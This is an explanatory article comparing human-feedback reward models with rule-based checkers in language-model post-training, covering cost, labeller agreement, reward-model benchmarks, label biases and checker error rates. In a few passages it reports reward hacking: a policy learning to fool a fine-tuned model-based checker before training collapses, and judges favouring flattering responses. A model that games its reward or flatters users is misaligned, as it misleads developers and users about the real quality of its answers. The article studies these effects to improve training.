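# Human-feedback rewards and rule-based rewards in language model post-training: cost, dependence on the reward model, and drift

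## Reinforcement learning after pretraining, with two sources of reward

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one.

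Most large training pipelines now use both sources of reward, and post-training has come to take up a large share of computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7% (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture at Cornell University).

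### From a pretrained model to a policy

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions like it, because either could plausibly come next on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

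The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains to imitate example responses written by people or a stronger model. This works well, but every training prompt needs a good example response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the developer DeepSeek, adds that human examples cap performance and may keep a model from finding better ways to reason than those people write down.

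Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score responses. Researchers call the language model in this setting the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. In each training step, the policy generates one or more complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model or checker scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO and GRPO, the two common algorithms, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. The updated policy generates the next batch of responses, so the training data change along with the model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the DeepSeek report, each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

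Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how reinforcement learning for language models differs from reinforcement learning in games or robotics. A game-playing program makes a long series of moves, each of which changes the position it faces next. In the standard language-model setting, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. The game-playing program also typically starts from random behaviour, whereas a language model can already write, translate and do some arithmetic, and further training could damage these abilities.

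### The objective

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a reward for positive sentiment and expected that a policy pursuing it without restraint would produce incoherent text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response to it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. The policy is π, and E is the average over prompts and the responses the policy samples. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning.

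The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, one samples many responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of the policy's probability for each response divided by the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how far it can change to increase reward.

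The effect of a given β depends on the size of the rewards. For one of their final models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave a correct answer 10 points and set β to 0.05. If training makes a particular response 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6 and the penalty is about 0.23, which is small compared with a reward of 10. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1 on the original model's responses, so the same penalty would be nearly a quarter of a standard deviation.

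Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses. In their writing tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the reward did not measure. The third purpose was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. This applies to learned rewards in particular, because a program that compares a number with 77 works equally well on ordinary and very odd responses.

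Both methods use the same formula. Lambert and colleagues replaced r in the RLHF objective with a verification function, which gives a fixed number of points for a correct response and zero for any other.

### Two prompts through the loop

Lambert's textbook illustrates the difference with a pair of prompts. One asks the model to explain opportunity cost in economics. The policy might sample three responses. The first defines it as the value of the next best alternative given up, and gives the example of wages lost by spending an hour studying. The second gives a similar definition in heavy jargon, and the third confuses opportunity cost with price. This prompt has no answer key, so the responses are judged on whether they are clear, accurate, complete and helpful. The reward model takes the prompt and one response at a time and gives each response a single score, say 1.3, 0.4 and −0.9. It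 was trained on earlier human comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. The update then makes the first response more likely and the third less likely.

The other prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. One response lists the eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a typeset box, which lets a short search pattern find the final answer. The checker compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1. A response that wrongly counts 1 as a prime arrives at 78 and gets 0. A response with two errors that cancel out also gets 1, because the check covers only the final answer. For programming problems, the checker runs the submitted code against test cases. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers might have to return the right values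 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

Once the rewards are computed, training works the same way whether they come from human feedback or rules. The algorithm receives only the scores, so a developer can swap one source for the other without changing the rest of the training loop.

### A short history

Rewards computed by a formula were used for text before rewards learned from human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues cite many earlier studies that trained translation and summarisation systems on BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that count the overlap between a system's output and a text written by a person. They were interested in tasks where such formulas are poor measures of what people want, so they applied a learned reward to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and after 5,000 such choices people preferred the tuned model's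 text to the original model's 86% of the time in tasks that asked for a particular style. Summarisation took 60,000 choices, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned the method into a general recipe with InstructGPT. It had three steps: SFT on about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning with PPO on 31,000 prompts. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had none of this training.

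Several groups meanwhile trained models on whether their answers were correct, mostly in mathematics. Tülu 3, an open recipe led by the Allen Institute for AI, gave the practice its present name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in November 2024. The recipe ended with a short RLVR stage on roughly 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts. Lambert recalls that the name was originally going to be "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". "Verifiable" is broader, because a programming task can have many correct solutions, and a test can check any of them without a reference answer.

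OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made this kind of training central to post-training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without SFT. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

In 2026 many developers began to train separate specialists, for mathematics or coding for example, and then combine them in one model. Others followed the method in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, in which a single student model generates its own responses and the specialists guide it token by token. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten such teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each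 trained with SFT and then RLVR in its own domain. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, list Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 among the models that did not use this approach.

### Two meanings of "rule-based reward"

DeepSeek and OpenAI have both used the phrase "rule-based reward", but for quite different things. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it means a deterministic check that uses no neural network for scoring. The reward is the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. The format reward depends on whether the model has put its reasoning between the designated tags.

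The rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) are written in ordinary English. The OpenAI researchers broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A language model with fixed weights estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is a weighted sum of these estimates plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates the company's use of the method to the launch of GPT-4.

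The rules in this second method are explicit and easy to revise, but a neural network has to judge whether they are met. When Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes against propositions that researchers had labelled by hand, average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Claims about the cost or reliability of an answer check therefore do not apply to this method. From here on, "rule-based reward" means a deterministic check, as DeepSeek uses the term.

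### What to compare, and why it is difficult

The choice of reward affects at least three things. The first is cost: human-feedback rewards require human labelling, rule-based rewards require problems with checkable answers, and both require computing. The second is reward-model coupling. A reward model learns from the responses of particular language models, so its accuracy can depend on how closely the current policy resembles them. The third is drift, which covers how far training moves the policy from the reference model and what changes in the model along the way.

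Published results seldom isolate any of these. InstructGPT started from a fine-tuned model and used PPO on open-ended requests from customers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and used GRPO on mathematics, code and logic. If one of them turned out to have drifted further, the reward would be only one of several possible causes. Comparing stages within a single project has the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 went through one round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, and a later round that added general requests and reward models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the two rounds differ in the range of tasks as well as in the reward.

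Drift also depends on the starting model. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR from two checkpoints of one model, using the same algorithm, reward and school-level arithmetic problems. The weaker checkpoint had been through fewer stages of training. Both could reach the same reward, but at the same β the weaker one ended up further from its reference model.

RLVR models also usually reason at length before answering, which RLHF models traditionally did not. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) separated the effect of reasoning from that of the reward by training pairs of models against the same preference-based reward model. One model in each pair wrote out its reasoning first and the other answered directly. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, the average over three chat benchmarks was 44.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without. This eight-point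 gap is large enough to mislead anyone who compares an ordinary RLHF model with a reasoning model and attributes the difference to the source of the reward. The paper also found that reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics did much worse at chat and creative writing than its own models, but those models were trained on different prompts as well as with a different reward.

Drift is difficult to measure because the reference model can change during training. InstructGPT's penalty measured distance from the SFT model throughout. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty measured drift over at most the last 400 steps of a run of more than 10,000.

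## Learning a reward from human comparisons

People cannot judge every rollout when a single training run, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, can produce more than five million. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model on them. The reward model can then score as many new responses as training requires.

### From prompts to comparisons

Collecting comparisons starts with prompts that resemble what users will ask. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT, with a limit of 200 per customer. Labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it plain instructions. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the final set, and classification and question answering about 18%.

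A language model then writes several responses to each prompt, and a labeller chooses between them. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. This is efficient because a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same training batch.

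The meaning of the labels depends on the instructions given to labellers. OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI used to judge the finished policy.

The reward model is usually a modified language model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model and replaced its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when the policy had 175 billion parameters, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

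### The Bradley–Terry model

The network outputs one number per response, but the labels only record which of two responses a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, connects the two. For a prompt x and responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all labelled pairs:

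loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37, if the labeller chose the first response, and −log(0.31), or about 1.17, if they chose the second. Each update raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

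The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. The zero point can even vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A poem with a score of 2 is therefore not necessarily a better response than a cover letter with a score of 1. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own example responses averaged 0.

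The reward scale also has no upper limit. If labellers always prefer one response to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, from about 0.007 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A simple answer check gives at most 1, for a correct answer. With a reward model, there may always be some response with a higher score, which is one reason long training can lead to over-optimisation.

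### How much people agree

The labels are noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but removing them still made it less accurate.

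Reward models in this period predicted a labeller's choices about as often as labellers agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The room left for improvement depends on how disagreement was distributed across the pairs of responses. If two labellers agree 73% of the time and opinion splits 84 to 16 on every pair, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual labeller 84% of the time. If the same rate of agreement comes from a mix of unanimous and evenly split pairs, the predictor would match only 73% of the time.

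Newer datasets contain real differences of opinion as well as carelessness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which several people judged the same material. In HelpSteer2, where people rate responses from 0 to 4, 43% of responses received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24% received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators picked different responses as better overall in 46% of pairs. But on harmlessness, annotators agreed fully 87% of the time.

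A single score hides such splits. Wang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores, which was wider for responses that people disagreed about. The spread also helps identify the model's unreliable judgements. On one benchmark's helpfulness pairs, excluding the 30% with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

### Accuracy by domain

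*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, largely avoids disagreement by testing reward models on responses that are objectively better or worse. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five domains, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the right ones.

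The table gives the results (in %) for three systems. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters. The other two are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

| Domain | What the good response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
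| Mathematics | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | Addresses the user's actual question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | Is one of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The small dedicated model had the best average of any system in the study, though Gemini easily beat it at mathematics. A reward model's skill at a subject seems to come largely from the language model it is built on. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues trained, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The Qwen family is known for mathematics.

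All three systems did worst on precise instructions, even though a short program can check many of these. Malik and colleagues used such programs to decide which responses were right. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the user asked for the letter p at least 15 times, and one response had 16 while the other had 13. A judge that could run code counted them and preferred the right response in all six trials, while a judge that could only read the text preferred the wrong one every time.

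Newer systems have improved the average only slightly. In a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*, Skywork-Reward-V2 still scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2. The best result was 86.0%, from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a library of checking procedures and, where available, reference material for the individual question. *Skill-RM* also reports results on IF-RewardBench, a harder test of instruction following that measures the correlation between a judge's ranking of responses and the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only 0.13, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.52 for the Qwen system.

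Other recent benchmarks cover tasks outside RewardBench 2. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell if an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just under the roughly 90% that the paper describes as a common working requirement for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good responses where only one suits the particular user. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the topic. The main test gave the reward models no information about the user, so these scores mostly show how much general ideas of quality overlap with what individual users want.

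Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses. Benchmark accuracy predicts performance much less well in reinforcement learning, where the match between the reward model and the policy also matters.

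### Reward models that explain their verdicts

Developers now train reward models to write an assessment before giving a verdict, as judges such as Gemini do. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for training these generative reward models. The model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique and names the better response. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model if its verdict matches a human or AI preference label. The reward model is therefore itself trained with a rule-based reward. Because the rule checks only the verdict, a poor critique that reaches the right one gets the same reward as a good critique.

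Training a judge on one kind of judgement can also make it less accurate on another. When Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on mathematics alone, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 87% to 96%, but its accuracy on safety fell from 72% to 69%. *VERA* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge's safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 81% to 50% after it was trained on general judgements and chat preferences.

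### Biases in the labels

Random errors in the labels partly cancel out over many comparisons, but consistent ones do not. If labellers tend to choose responses with a certain feature, the reward model can learn to reward the feature itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length, while changing as little else as possible. It then compared the choices of people, four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

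The link between annotators' labels and reward model scores is clearest for formatting. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled test, the models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People in the same test chose it about as often, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence that the models greatly exaggerate human preference. On this evidence, the bias is mostly a human one, though it may still be undesirable.

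Models preferred the padded version of a response in 60.1% of cases, and reward models often disagreed with the majority of people about which version was better. The disagreement was greatest for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. Annotators chose the response containing jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data, so the reward models seem to have amplified a slight preference.

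How much a reward favours agreement with the user depends partly on who supplies the labels. People and the reward models chose a flattering response over a neutral one about half the time, while the general-purpose judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human labellers with such judges may therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that the human labels did not have.

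Labelling instructions can also have side effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims and the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general.

Developers can correct some of these biases with extra training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues created pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature, and retrained the reward models on them. The models' conflicts with the human majority fell on average from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, but rose slightly for flattery and structure. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed both the biases and the improvement. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which does test for this kind of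 error, because a reward model scores well on it only if it favors substance over polish.

### When the feedback comes from an AI

Much of what is still called human feedback now comes from language models, which are cheaper and faster than people. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek report, describes two reward models for general requests.

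DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, one of its earlier language models. The order of the responses can influence a language model's judgement, so DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, with the order assigned at random, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model could not learn simply to prefer longer ones. These steps don't correct any other biases in V3's judgements, such as a preference for flattery.

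The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines, rather than on pairs. Unlike comparisons, these labels can indicate whether a response is acceptable in itself. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it, while the safety model evaluated the reasoning as well.

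### Using the comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to produce the response. The loss falls when training raises this quantity for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or loop of sampling and scoring responses, but it still relies on pairwise data, including any noise and bias in the labels. A reward model can still help produce the pairs. In one experiment in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as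 a pair for DPO. The model's average score on instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 57.9, slightly above the 56.6 it reached with GRPO using the same reward model.

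## Computing a reward with rules and tests

Computing a reward with a program requires no preference data, but the program needs something to test responses against and sometimes scores them incorrectly.

### The main kinds of check

For a mathematics problem, the checker must first find the final answer in the response, so developers usually ask the model to put it in a box or between tags. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this also separates the final answer from the same number appearing earlier in the reasoning. The checker then removes differences in spacing and notation and tests whether the answer equals the stored one. Simple checkers compare characters, while others, such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify, interpret the mathematical notation and can recognise many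 equivalent expressions.

For a programming problem, the checker can either reward only code that passes every test or give partial credit. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used problems with three tests each and set the reward to the fraction passed, so a program that passed two got 0.67. A response without a properly marked block of code got −0.25.

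A format check needs only the response, and tests whether the required tags or sections are present. Checks on stated constraints work similarly. If the user asks for a text without the letter u, a one-line program can return 1 when the letter is absent. An empty response would also get 1, so developers have to combine such a check with another measure of quality.

Proof checkers are the strictest kind. Lean, the best known, checks a proof of a mathematical statement, both written in its formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. But somebody has to translate the original problem into that language, and Lean doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed mechanically. Some statements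 were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

DeepSeek-R1's rule-based reward combines two of these checks. Guo and colleagues give the formula as

Reward_rule = Reward_acc + Reward_format

with equal weights. Suppose each part is worth 1 point. A correct answer with its reasoning in the right tags gets 2, and a wrong answer without the tags gets 0. A correct answer without the tags gets 1, the same as a wrong answer with them. This matters mostly early in training. GRPO compares each response with the others to the same question, so once they all have the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and no longer affects the update.

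### Correct answers marked wrong, and bad reasoning marked right

Plesner and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that a simple checker would reject. The stored answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), and the response ends with 1/e² − 1/6. These are equal, since splitting the fraction gives 6/(6e²) − e²/(6e²) = 1/e² − 1/6, but a checker that compares characters returns a reward of 0. If other responses to the question get 1, training then makes this correct response less likely.

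A checker that can do algebra would accept this answer, but some equivalences depend on context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90° in geometry, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected correct answers mainly because the response or the stored answer contained words.

The opposite problem arises when a bad method happens to give the right answer. Suppose a model is asked to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms and gets 1/4 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the bottom. The reward is 1, even though the same method would turn 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the false rule. This counts as a checker error only if the developer wants to reward sound reasoning and not just correct answers.

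A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always getting those right, and guesses at random on the rest. If each question has four options, the model gets 40% right by reasoning and another 15% by luck, so more than a quarter of the rewarded responses are guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, random guesses almost never succeed, but flawed reasoning still can because it is not random.

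DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its final answers and format, to leave the model free to find its own ways of reasoning. A developer who also wants to reward the reasoning steps can train a process reward model, which scores each step. But the reward is then learned again, from labels that contain errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known dataset of step labels, are wrong.

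### How often checkers are wrong

A checker classifies responses as correct or incorrect, so two rates describe its errors. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. If a pass is worth 1 point, correct responses get an average reward of 1 − FNR and incorrect ones an average of FPR. The difference is

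J = 1 − FNR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The table gives error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from two studies, with J calculated from them. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Checker | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
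| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as checker, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, other mathematics data | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models err more often by accepting wrong ones. The reward model in the last row is an exception, but its test used artificially corrupted answers.

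To measure errors in rule-based checking, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, generated two responses to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether the responses matched the stored answers. Its judgements agreed closely with human annotators' judgements. When the three most popular rule-based checkers accepted a response from a strong reasoning model, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and about 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct responses. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct responses from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

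Small details of a checker's setup can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of the answers. Comparing two training runs therefore requires knowing the exact configuration of each checker.

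Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests cannot cover every case. The original tests for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger suite had errors too. Language models can also write tests that are too strict. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair a faulty suite were defective and rejected the reference solution.

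The errors of rules and models partly complement each other, so Huang and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid checker. It accepts every response the rules accept and uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge the rest. This recovered about 3% of correct responses, and more than 98% of the responses the hybrid accepted were correct. They then used the hybrid to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training. The score peaked at 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid.

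*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. But a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not reliably predict how well it will work in training. Huang and colleagues improved the small model's accuracy as a judge by fine-tuning it, but the policy learned to fool it. The policy's score peaked at only 55.6, and training later collapsed.

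### How much error training tolerates

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to a question from each response's reward. If errors are random, this removes the points that wrong answers get by mistake and leaves a training signal proportional to J. (GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.) According to Gupta and Joshi, the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a policy will learn more slowly when J is positive but small, learn nothing when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Its experiments on programming problems agreed, except that the type of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

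Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye tested random errors by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 MBPP problems and corrupting the test results. In the main experiment, they reversed the results for all responses to a problem with probability p. Performance late in training was within 1 percentage point of the uncorrupted run for p up to 20%, 2 points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than 1 point.

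Reversing all the results for a problem also reverses the direction of the update from it. If a fraction p of problems have reversed results, the average update is therefore 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20%, it is 60% as large but still points in the right direction. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed results on one pass usually had correct results on the next. Errors in individual responses did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score by about 4 points, although this estimate comes from only two runs of each kind.

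Tolerance for incorrect rewards also depends on the model. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen2.5 model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while a Llama 3.1 model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by studying wrong answer keys. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a dataset whose stored answers were supposedly the model's own mistakes, and found that it still improved a lot. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers and found that 16.4% were correct. When they removed the correct ones and trained the model again, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a clean answer key, depending on the benchmark. It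 did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

They also tested the effect of errors made by people. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 randomly sampled examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A wrong answer in the key causes the same error every time the question comes up, so these errors don't average out as random ones do. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong answers rewarded exactly the mistakes the model was most likely to make. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish systematic from random errors, and add that false positives are most damaging when the policy can learn to trigger them. The error rate still matters, since Zhu and Kang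 measured an average loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong.

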